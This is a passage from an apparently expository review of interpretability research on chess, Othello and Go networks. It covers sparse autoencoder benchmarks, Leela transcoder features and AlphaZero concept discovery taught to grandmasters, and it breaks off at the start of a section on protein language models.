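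This rule sets no minimum for recall. A feature that is active in only one of every 50 positions with a knight on f3 still helps if the knight is almost always there when the feature is active.

The scoring excludes empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so anyone who knows the move number can guess much of the board. The first layer contains very little information about the board, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its features scored 0.52 for reconstruction when pieces on their starting squares were included and 0.01 when they were excluded.

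The best results for the placement of pieces were:

| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first row shows that the autoencoders' scores depend on what the network learned in training. The probes show that a weighted sum of activations can recover almost every piece, so missing information can't explain why the autoencoders scored lower. An appendix to the paper gives the autoencoders lower scores for the same properties, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, possibly because these scores come from a different autoencoder. Reconstruction is well above coverage in both sets of scores.

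### A castled king split between four features

In the earlier castling example, a perfect detector of one formation scored only 0.40 for the broader concept, but several such detectors together can still score high on reconstruction. Suppose White's king is on g1 in 400 of 1,000 positions, always in one of four formations that occur 100 times each. One formation has a rook on f1 and a knight on f3, another has the rook on e1 instead, and so on. The dictionary has no feature for "king on g1", but it has a perfect detector for each formation.

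| Scored against "king on g1" | Active, king on g1 | Active, king elsewhere | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four features | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| The four features together | 400 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Coverage uses the first row, because it looks for one feature that matches the whole property. Reconstruction uses the second. All four features qualify for "king on g1", and one of them is active whenever the king is there. The first feature also qualifies for "rook on f1" and "knight on f3", so it puts three pieces on the board at once. (The pawns on f2, g2 and h2 don't count, since they are on their starting squares.)

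Coverage therefore penalises features more specific than the catalogue's entries, while reconstruction does not. Such features would resemble the chunks in chess masters' memory.

Karvonen and colleagues explain the gap between their two scores in much the same way. They found many features that precisely detect a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Coverage is based on F1 scores, so the average of 0.48 could come from features with a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.32. It could also come from features with a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.32, which would be useless for reconstruction. The reconstruction score of 0.85 shows that precise features are common enough to rebuild most of the board.

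### Other explanations for the gap

The chunk-like features may come from the autoencoder and not from the network. Suppose the network represents the king on g1, the rook on f1 and the knight on f3 along three perpendicular directions of length 1, and that all three pieces are present:

h = d₁ + d₂ + d₃.

An autoencoder with a feature for each piece needs three coefficients of 1, which add up to 3. An autoencoder with a single feature of length 1 for the whole group, pointing along d₁ + d₂ + d₃, needs one coefficient of √3, or about 1.73. Both rebuild h exactly, but the second has a smaller sparsity penalty. Training can thus favour a combined feature for pieces that often appear together, even if the network treats them separately. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes this problem as feature composition.

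There is good evidence that this network uses directions for single pieces. When Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction for one piece, such as "my pawn on c2", from the activations, 90.4% of the moves the network chose were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 41.0% without the subtraction. If the goal is to find the units that the network uses, an autoencoder that doesn't isolate these directions has partly failed, even if its combined features look familiar to a chess player.

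The gap could also arise without chunks, if a dictionary lacks features for rare placements. Coverage gives "white king on g1" the same weight as "white king on b6", which hardly ever happens. Reconstruction averages over positions, so common placements dominate. Missing the rare ones would therefore lower coverage a lot but reconstruction very little. Cao and colleagues, who used both scores in November 2026, warn that the two measure different tasks.

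Cao and colleagues also found that coverage in Othello can't exceed 0.667, because the program ignores empty squares but still counts them when it divides by the number of properties. The 0.52 that Karvonen and colleagues reported for Othello would then be 78% of the highest possible score. Cao and colleagues don't give a maximum for chess.

Results from other networks and autoencoders give mixed evidence about these explanations. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained chess models for *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* and scored the individual neurons without an autoencoder. A standard model reached 0.356 for coverage and 0.608 for reconstruction, and a model designed to have few active neurons reached 0.428 and 0.840. So a flaw in autoencoders can't be the only cause of the gap, although rare placements would lower coverage for these neurons too.

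Changing the design of the autoencoder doesn't help much either. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a design that learns broad and specific features together, and it scored about the same as the others on this benchmark. Larger dictionaries improved both scores in the original study, though. If the additional features had mostly divided formations more finely, coverage should have fallen, so the smaller dictionaries were probably missing some features.

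The most useful evidence would be the precision and recall of the best feature for each of the 768 placements. High precision and low recall for common placements would support the chunk-like explanation, and low scores confined to rare placements would count against it.

### Check, forks and pins

Karvonen and colleagues give separate scores for the other concepts in the catalogue. The table shows the probes' F1 scores for five of these concepts.

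| Concept | Linear probe | Reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

For forks and pins, coverage is higher than reconstruction. The dictionary has features loosely related to these tactics, but few reach a precision of 0.95, so the example of the castled king doesn't apply. The probes did poorly too. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't represent these concepts linearly, and they leave open whether it represents them at all. A player rated 1300 misses many forks, so a network at that level may not compute them reliably.

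Coverage alone can mislead, as the last column shows. For "can give check", the trained network scores only 0.02 more than one with random weights. A feature that is always active has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of positions in which the concept is true. If a player can give check in 35% of positions, such a feature scores 0.52 without detecting anything. Karvonen and colleagues add that some concepts follow from the move number or the notation. For example, players lose bishops as the game goes on, and castling has its own symbol in the text.

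The perfect score for "check" is also easy to explain, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports that when the sign was left out, almost none of the features that normally predict check were active, and the network had almost a 40% chance of predicting an illegal move that ignored the check. The network does use these features, since setting them to high values made it much more likely to move its king. But they seem to detect the plus sign far more than the attack on the king, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two because they always occur together in its games.

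Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions" and that the catalogue may leave out important features or strategic ideas. It omits player skill, which Karvonen's earlier paper showed the network estimates in order to predict moves well. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for a probe of a network with random weights. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a direction for high skill to the activations raised the network's win rate from 15.7% to 31.3%.

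Playing strength is a familiar concept, but it isn't in the catalogue because every entry is a property of the board. A feature that tracked playing strength perfectly would add nothing to coverage for any listed concept. The omission probably matters less in the sixth layer, which the benchmark examines, because the probe for skill worked best in the last layer. Still, the omission shows that a catalogue can miss important concepts that people have words for.

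### How researchers extracted features from Leela

Leela Chess Zero is a better place to look for concepts that strong players lack. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines one of its networks, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

They used transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It takes the input x of one block and predicts the block's output y:

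z = the 30 largest entries of (Ex + b), with all others set to zero,

y ≈ Dz + c.

Training sets the numbers in tables E and D and the constants b and c. Each entry of z is a feature, and the corresponding column of D is the direction it adds to the output. Lin and colleagues used a similar method for attention, the part of the network that moves information between squares. Each attention feature also shows which squares its information came from.

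Each of the network's 15 layers has 16,384 features of each kind, or 491,520 in total. The imitation is approximate and accounts for more than 60% of the variation in every layer's outputs.

Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where a feature was most active, guessed what it detected, and wrote the guess as a rule that a computer could check. They counted a feature as active on a square if it exceeded 10% of its highest value. Their table contains 21 features, including these:

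| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight is on the square | 100% | 100% |
| The network's preferred move ends on the square | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| An opponent's rook defends the square along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The opponent's queen threatens mate in one on the square | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The square has the same colour as the one under the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
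| The network's preferred move starts from the square | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Every position with a legal move has exactly one square from which the preferred move starts. The last feature is active on only 1.7% of these squares, so its F1 score for "starting square" is about 0.03, and it would count as a failure when scored against a catalogue. But when the feature is active, it is on a starting square 88% of the time. It presumably detects the starting squares of a particular type of move, which the "starting square" rule doesn't describe.

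### Feature splitting

Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting, where several narrow features together cover what a person would regard as one concept. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. It also describes a related problem, feature absorption, where a general feature is inactive on cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a feature for women's names might be active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature.

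Splitting usually gets worse as dictionaries grow. *C²R* (2026) traces both problems to a training objective that considers each input separately and so doesn't encourage an autoencoder to use the same feature for the same concept across inputs. It proposes an extra penalty that reduces both problems without making reconstruction worse. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains splitting more in terms of the network. Some properties may need several dimensions, as a position on a map needs two. If an autoencoder is limited to fewer active features for such a property than the property has dimensions, it must split the property into many features to reconstruct the activations accurately.

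Splitting is a plausible explanation for the starting-square feature, but it needs further testing. Researchers could write a narrower rule and see whether recall rises while precision stays high. Lin and colleagues say they are still working on more precise rules. Researchers could also look for the sibling features that should be active on the other 98% of starting squares. Finding them would still not show whether the network distinguishes these types of move or the transcoder has divided one concept arbitrarily.

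A feature with low recall can still matter to the network's play. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate on h7, which Black's rook on f7 doesn't defend because a black knight on g7 is in the way. The feature for squares that an opponent's rook defends, which has an F1 score of only 0.38, was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the checkmating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, a drop that the feature's label predicts.

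Only 11 of the 21 features reach the 95% precision that board reconstruction requires, fewer than the first rows of the table suggest. These include just one of the six features that Lin and colleagues classify as complex tactics. They note that their test counts even fairly weak activations on irrelevant squares as errors. For the mate-threat feature, a third of the activations don't fit the rule, so the label may be incomplete as well as too broad.

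### Selected features and weaker judges

Lin and colleagues put these 21 features in the table because they could interpret them, so the scores are not evidence about a typical feature among the other 491,499. Some features remained difficult to interpret, and Lin and colleagues mention several possible causes, including transcoder errors and people's limited ability to understand what matters on the board.

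Three chess players also rated features and neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistent the activations looked. The transcoder features averaged 4.15, the attention features 3.73, and the network's own neurons 2.05. When rating transcoder features and neurons, the players didn't know which were which. This is good evidence that the features are easier for people to recognise than the neurons.

The ratings are much weaker evidence about what a strong network represents. The players had chess ratings of over 2100, 2000 and 1000, and the network beat the strongest of them 5–0 without search. A feature that looked inconsistent to them might have been a meaningless mixture, or it might have followed a pattern they couldn't see. In one position in the paper, only a knight sacrifice on e5 keeps White's advantage. The network ranked it as the best move, but Lin and colleagues note that even a player as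 strong as their 2100-rated judge might miss it and develop a bishop instead. Players who wouldn't find such a move may also have trouble recognising the features behind it.

Some evidence suggests that chess networks also represent patterns that chess vocabulary describes less well. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports features for lesser-known patterns, as well as for forks and pins, in a network design used both to predict human moves and to strengthen Leela. A grandmaster may know patterns that are new to most players, so these features don't yet show that the networks have concepts people lack.

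### Where the methods stand in 2026

Researchers still use and modify sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a new variant. Cao and colleagues used eight autoencoder designs to look for illegal moves in Othello-GPT, measuring how much the activations changed from one move to the next. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time with the original activations and about 75% of the time with the best autoencoder's features. So an autoencoder can be useful in ways that a catalogue of pieces on squares doesn't measure.

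It is much less certain whether the features are the network's own units. Separate training runs can produce different dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The paper also compares fully trained autoencoders on real language models with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and worked about as well for changing the model's behaviour.

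Karvonen and colleagues instead randomised the chess network's weights and then trained an ordinary autoencoder on it. This control shows that the scores depend on what the network has learned, but not how much they depend on the autoencoder finding the right directions. Scoring a partly random dictionary on the trained chess network would show how much of the 0.85 reconstruction score comes from the autoencoder's training.

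## Concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Showing that a chess network has a concept people lack requires a network stronger than any human player and judges who know as much chess as almost anyone alive. Schut and colleagues had both in AlphaZero and four of the world's best players. They looked for concepts in the network's activations without starting from a list of human ones, then tried to teach the players what they found. The journal version of their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (*PNAS*, 2025), reports some of the results differently.

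Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They also assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, so they would miss any concept that AlphaZero represents in another form. A linear probe makes the same assumption, but it needs labelled examples, and nobody can label positions for an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's choices instead of labels.

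### The line AlphaZero chose and the lines it rejected

Before AlphaZero moves, it searches a tree of possible moves and replies. Its network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and the search visits promising branches more often. This produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. If there is a reason for the preference, positions along the preferred line should have more of some property than positions along a rejected line.

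Let zₜ⁺ be a layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ the activations after t moves of a rejected one. The method looks for the vector v, with one weight for each activation, that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t.

The sum is the same sparsity penalty that McGrath and colleagues used in their probes. It is used here to leave out irrelevant information. The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. The solver also has to exclude a vector of zeros, which would satisfy all the inequalities. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall, and standard software can find it reliably.

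Suppose a layer had only two activations. After one move, the preferred line exceeds the rejected line by 2 on the first activation and by 1 on the second. After two moves, the differences are 2 and −1. For the preferred line to score at least 1 higher on v each time, we need 2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0). The second entry is 0 because the second activation is higher for the preferred line after one move but higher for the rejected line after two.

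Schut and colleagues reversed the inequalities for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They also ignored pairs of lines with similar evaluations and visit counts, since AlphaZero's choice between them might be arbitrary.

A layer has up to 16,384 activations, and one pair of lines gives far fewer inequalities, so some vector will almost always satisfy them. To narrow the options, Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred line. They accept that many of the resulting vectors still represent familiar concepts or apply only to a single position, so a vector that satisfies the inequalities is only a candidate.

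The researchers chose positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. At that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. Whatever explains their disagreements probably appeared late in training, after AlphaZero had learned the basics.

### A weaker AlphaZero as the student

If a concept is useful knowledge, a player who lacks it should improve after learning it. Schut and colleagues first tested this on earlier versions of AlphaZero. For each candidate vector, they collected other positions in which the preferred and rejected lines satisfied the same inequalities. They call these positions prototypes, and they used them as follows:

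1. They chose as the student the latest earlier version of AlphaZero whose first choice of move matched the finished network's on fewer than 20% of the test prototypes.
2. They trained the student on a separate set of prototypes to imitate the finished network's move probabilities.
3. They measured how often its first choice now matched the finished network's on the test prototypes.

Other students received positions drawn at random from AlphaZero's games. This control matters because any lesson from a much stronger player might help.

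The students taught with prototypes improved more on unseen prototypes than the control students did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that takes AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. They also improved more than the control students on random positions. The prototypes were apparently better chess lessons in general, so part of the gain may have little to do with the particular concept.

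This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. According to the journal version, the figure results from the rule for choosing a student, so it isn't the share of AlphaZero's concepts that can't be taught. Many candidates presumably failed the filter because no earlier version of the network disagreed with the finished one often enough to serve as the student, so teaching them was never tried.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

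A concept can be teachable even if every grandmaster already knows it. To look for concepts that people lack, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran the network on 17,184 positions, put the activations into a separate table for each kind of game, with one row per position, and calculated each table's rank. Rank is the number of independent directions in the rows. For example, the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) have a rank of 2, because the last is the sum of the other two.

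| Rank | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer of the network's main body, and layer 23 belongs to the part that proposes moves. AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than human games in both layers, by 412 in layer 19 and by 227 in layer 23. Schut and colleagues see this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games do not, and they searched for new concepts in these two layers.

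The evidence is weaker than it looks because the tables show how AlphaZero represents the two sets of positions, but not how a grandmaster does. A grandmaster might understand a position from one of AlphaZero's games without ever having reached one like it. AlphaZero also learned from its own games, so it may just make finer distinctions among the positions it was trained on. The 412 additional directions are not 412 concepts either, since a concept can use several directions and several concepts can share one.

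A larger variety of positions could also raise the rank. Schut and colleagues dismiss this explanation because AlphaZero's games have the slightly lower input rank. But there are 736 ways to place one of the 12 kinds of piece on a square it can legally occupy, and both input ranks are close to that number. If the input rank mostly reflects single placements, we can't use it to tell which set of games has more unusual combinations of pieces.

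The novelty filter applies the same comparison to individual vectors. It takes the k most important directions in the activations from human games, h₁ to hₖ, and the k most important from AlphaZero's games, a₁ to aₖ. It then calculates how well each set can rebuild a candidate v:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²,

where each minimum is over the coefficients β or γ. Suppose v = (3, 4), k is 1, the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The human direction leaves an error of 4² = 16 and AlphaZero's leaves 3² = 9, so the novelty is 7. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better for every k they tried. This removed a further 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

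Requiring a positive score for every k is strict, but the comparison favours AlphaZero. The candidate vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should usually reconstruct them better than directions from human games, whether or not people already know the concept. The filter would be more convincing if it reliably rejected vectors for familiar concepts found in the same AlphaZero games.

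### Teaching four grandmasters

The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* lists the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. Kramnik had co-written the earlier study of AlphaZero, so at least one player already knew its style well.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they had two hours to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and the lines of play from its search. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them, or told them which puzzles belonged together.

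| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The counts for each player come from the journal version, and the totals are their sums. The preprint gave only percentages, including 44% (7 out of 16) for the fourth player's final score. The journal version changed this to 7 out of 15 but still lists the old gain of 6 percentage points. Either way, the fourth player solved one more puzzle than before.

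Four players are too few to rule out chance. If each had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would still have improved one time in 16. The results for the 13 concepts are a little more informative, with scores rising on eight, staying the same on three and falling on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error must be wrong, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with an average of 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, and the evidence is weaker still because results from the same player aren't independent. The journal version appropriately presents the result only as a "proof of concept".

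Even if the improvement is real, it has several possible explanations. One is that the grandmasters worked on different puzzles before and after the teaching. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles at random, which prevents systematic bias, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

Schut and colleagues also scored the grandmasters' answers by whether they matched AlphaZero's moves. They did not limit the puzzles to positions with a single best move, and in the preprint they discuss puzzles whose solutions are open to dispute. A grandmaster who found an equally good alternative could therefore be marked wrong, and could later gain points by guessing AlphaZero's moves better. Grading each move by how much it worsens the position would avoid most of this problem.

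The most serious weakness is the lack of a control group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a strong player might look harder for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. They had used the right control with the student networks, training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Without a matching group of grandmasters, we can't tell whether the players learned the selected concepts or just benefited from spending an hour with AlphaZero's analysis.

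People may be able to learn a good deal from engines through ordinary games and analysis. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examined professional Go games from 1980 to 2026. They used an engine's predictions of who will end up controlling each point to measure how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and disputed areas depend on each other. This dependence was higher in professional games after 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, and close to the level in games played by the engine Leela Zero. AlphaGo can't be the whole cause, because the rise began around 2008. But if engines contributed to the rise, professionals learned something from them about handling the whole board without anyone extracting a concept for them.

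### A queen sacrifice and two pawn moves

The journal version describes one concept in detail. A grandmaster solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3 on move 9, a natural way to develop a piece towards the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. In its main line, Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

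A later queen sacrifice works or fails depending on that pawn. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures the black pawn that ends up there. Black's other knight then moves to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen, and then takes the bishop. By the usual piece values, White has given up nine points for six. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

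In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. Five moves later, in one line, it sacrifices a pawn by advancing it to b4, even though White's king on b1 needs the cover. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two examples have in common or what makes them a distinct concept to AlphaZero. Their description would fit many good chess moves, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether a new position is an example. The vector v gives a definite answer for every position, but using it requires running AlphaZero.

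The preprint also presents a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. The solutions to its puzzles include two pawn advances by White, 33.g4 and 18.a4, on opposite sides of the board. To interpret such concepts, Schut and colleagues drew a graph that connects the new vectors to vectors for named concepts, based on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The graph connects the concept with the queen sacrifice to White's space and recapturing pieces, and the one with the pawn advances to rook activity and king safety. Any club player knows these terms, so the concept with the pawn advances probably wasn't hard to learn because of unfamiliar components.

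### New concepts or new priorities

Later papers describe the study by Schut and colleagues in quite different ways. Lin and colleagues credit it with finding "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans", whereas Lomasov and colleagues describe it as an analysis of how AlphaZero develops human-interpretable concepts. Both descriptions are compatible with the study's definition of "superhuman knowledge", which includes knowledge that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they do have. By this definition, AlphaZero could have superhuman knowledge even if grandmasters already had all of its concepts.

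A person and an engine can use the same concepts and choose different moves only because they weight those concepts differently. Suppose both score a move by adding up its effects on material and space, and a sacrifice loses three points of material and gains two of space. A person who weights the two equally scores it at −3 + 2 = −1 and rejects it, while an engine that gives material half as much weight as space scores it at −1.5 + 2 = +0.5 and plays it.

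The method can't distinguish a new concept from a combination of familiar ones. If AlphaZero has a direction for material and another for space, a weighted sum of the two is also a direction, and it may well satisfy all the inequalities that the optimisation uses to find concepts.

The graph suggests that AlphaZero's concepts are combinations of familiar ones, but it can't settle the matter either. According to the preprint, the graph contains 29% of all possible connections. If a vector had a 29% chance of being connected to each of ten named concepts, it would be connected to at least one of them about 97% of the time. Even a new concept would therefore probably be connected to a familiar one, such as space or king safety.

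Schut and colleagues argue that a concept can be new even if its parts are familiar. Any complex idea will be related to general ones such as sacrifice or long-term weakness, and any description of it has to use existing words. For example, someone can explain a pin completely in terms of lines, pieces and the king, but a beginner who learns to see pins has learned something new. To count as new in this sense, a concept made of familiar parts should help people recognise cases they haven't seen before. The third phase tested this, but the result is ambiguous because there was no control group.

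A more direct test would be to approximate v as closely as possible using the directions for named concepts, then subtract that approximation from v. If the remainder still separates AlphaZero's preferred lines from its rejected ones in new positions, the named concepts don't fully account for v. If it doesn't, v was probably a new weighting of those concepts. The novelty filter does something similar, but it uses directions from human games as a whole. Those directions include everything AlphaZero represents about human positions, whether or not people have a concept for it.

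Schut and colleagues themselves suggest an explanation closer to new priorities. They suspect that people have stronger expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more easily between the two sides of the board. In another of their examples, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Players have words for everything in this plan, but giving up the attack is unusual.

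*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers a third explanation, which is that players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they overlook something later in the line. The queen sacrifice fits this explanation well. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, and the move to g5 is better than the one to e3 largely because of a capture four moves later. A grandmaster who knew every relevant concept could still miss that capture because they calculate less well than AlphaZero.

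But an hour of study can't have made the grandmasters much better at calculating. If the lesson did help them, it probably changed which moves they thought were worth calculating. Chase and Simon's theory would predict this change in priorities, since a familiar pattern brings certain moves to mind. A priority that applies only in positions of a certain type also starts to resemble a template. So when a new priority depends on recognising the right kind of position, it is hard to distinguish from a new concept.

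Familiar ideas can also help explain the choices of a different engine, Stockfish 18. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write short programs that check whether a position has a given property, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". They kept properties that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and used them to explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another. Many of the properties combine several familiar ideas.

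To test an explanation, Press and Golubev generated unseen positions that follow from each of the two moves. A good property should be true in eight positions where the better move has preserved an advantage, and false in eight that follow the weaker move and eight more where play began like the good lines but included a later mistake. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies, averaged over 100 starting positions. The best set of properties, written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 0.296. The same model scored 0.031 when it proposed explanations without first building up a tested set.

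Both results are poor. Tossing a coin for each position would average about 0.35, although a property unrelated to the advantage would do much worse, because it tends to be true in all of these similar positions or false in all of them.

However, choosing the best property for each starting position in hindsight, from all those the eight language models selected, gave an average of 0.660. Some of this is luck, since there were up to 24 properties to choose from and only 24 positions to test each one on. Still, it suggests that a suitable combination of familiar ideas often exists, and that much of the difficulty is knowing which one matters in a given position. This supports the view that engines differ from people partly in their priorities, but only indirectly, because Press and Golubev measured how well the properties separate good positions from bad ones, not whether Stockfish uses them.

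### Concepts that teaching cannot reveal

By design, every success in this study is a concept that someone could learn. The grandmasters' scores on a concept's puzzles would not improve if the concept were beyond every human player, but also if the vector were meaningless, four examples were too few, or the new puzzles happened to be harder. The study therefore can't distinguish a concept that people are unable to learn from a failed extraction. Scores stayed level or fell on five concepts, and any number of them might belong to either group. According to the preprint, some may have been too hard for people.

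The earlier filters narrow the search further. A weaker version of AlphaZero had to be able to learn each concept from a small set of examples, so concepts that take long training to learn would tend to drop out. This student network is also a poor stand-in for a person. It has the same architecture as its teacher and comes from the same training run, so it may easily learn things that no person could. It may also miss things that a grandmaster would understand at once from a few well-chosen examples.

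The eight improvements out of 13 don't measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn, because the 13 came from the 1.75% of candidates that passed both filters. The candidates came only from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. Schut and colleagues chose this design to find knowledge that people could use. They compare their target to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

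To support the claim that people can't learn some concept, researchers would first have to show that the network uses it, for example by changing the activations along v and checking that the network's moves change as predicted. They would then have to give strong players far more time and many more examples. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, to find out why their plans fail. If players kept failing under those conditions, it wouldn't prove that the concept is unlearnable, but it would be much better evidence than failure after an hour.

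Outside researchers can't run this experiment on AlphaZero because DeepMind has not released it. The puzzles from the grandmaster study are public, but not the players' individual answers. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the approach to Leela Chess Zero, and its code is public. It compares better and worse lines of play, as Schut and colleagues did, but uses a sparse autoencoder to look for many concepts at once.

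## Features missing from expert catalogues in biology and pathology

Schut and colleagues couldn't distinguish a concept too hard for people from a meaningless vector, partly because they had only AlphaZero to determine which positions belonged to the concept. In biology and medicine, researchers can check a feature against evidence from outside the model, such as whether a stretch of protein has a certain structure or whether patients whose tumours contain a certain pattern die sooner than others. Experts in these fields also know that their catalogues are incomplete, so a feature that fits no entry may be real but not yet catalogued.

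### Scoring protein features against Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in millions of these strings, without labels describing what the proteins do. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2. Each of its six layers produces 320 activations per amino acid, which the autoencoders decomposed into 10,240 features.

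Simon and Zou's catalogue was Swiss-Prot, the curator-reviewed part of the protein database UniProt. Its entries record, for example, which amino acids form a binding site or belong to a domain, a section of a protein with its own structure and function. They took 433 concepts from 50,000 proteins, using half the proteins to find matches and the other half to confirm them.

The usual definition of recall would have hidden many good matches. One feature is active on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which belongs to a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision on the 45 domains in the test was perfect. But each domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 score would have been about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore kept the usual precision, counted in amino acids, but counted whole domains for recall:

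recall = labelled domains with at least one active amino acid / all labelled domains.

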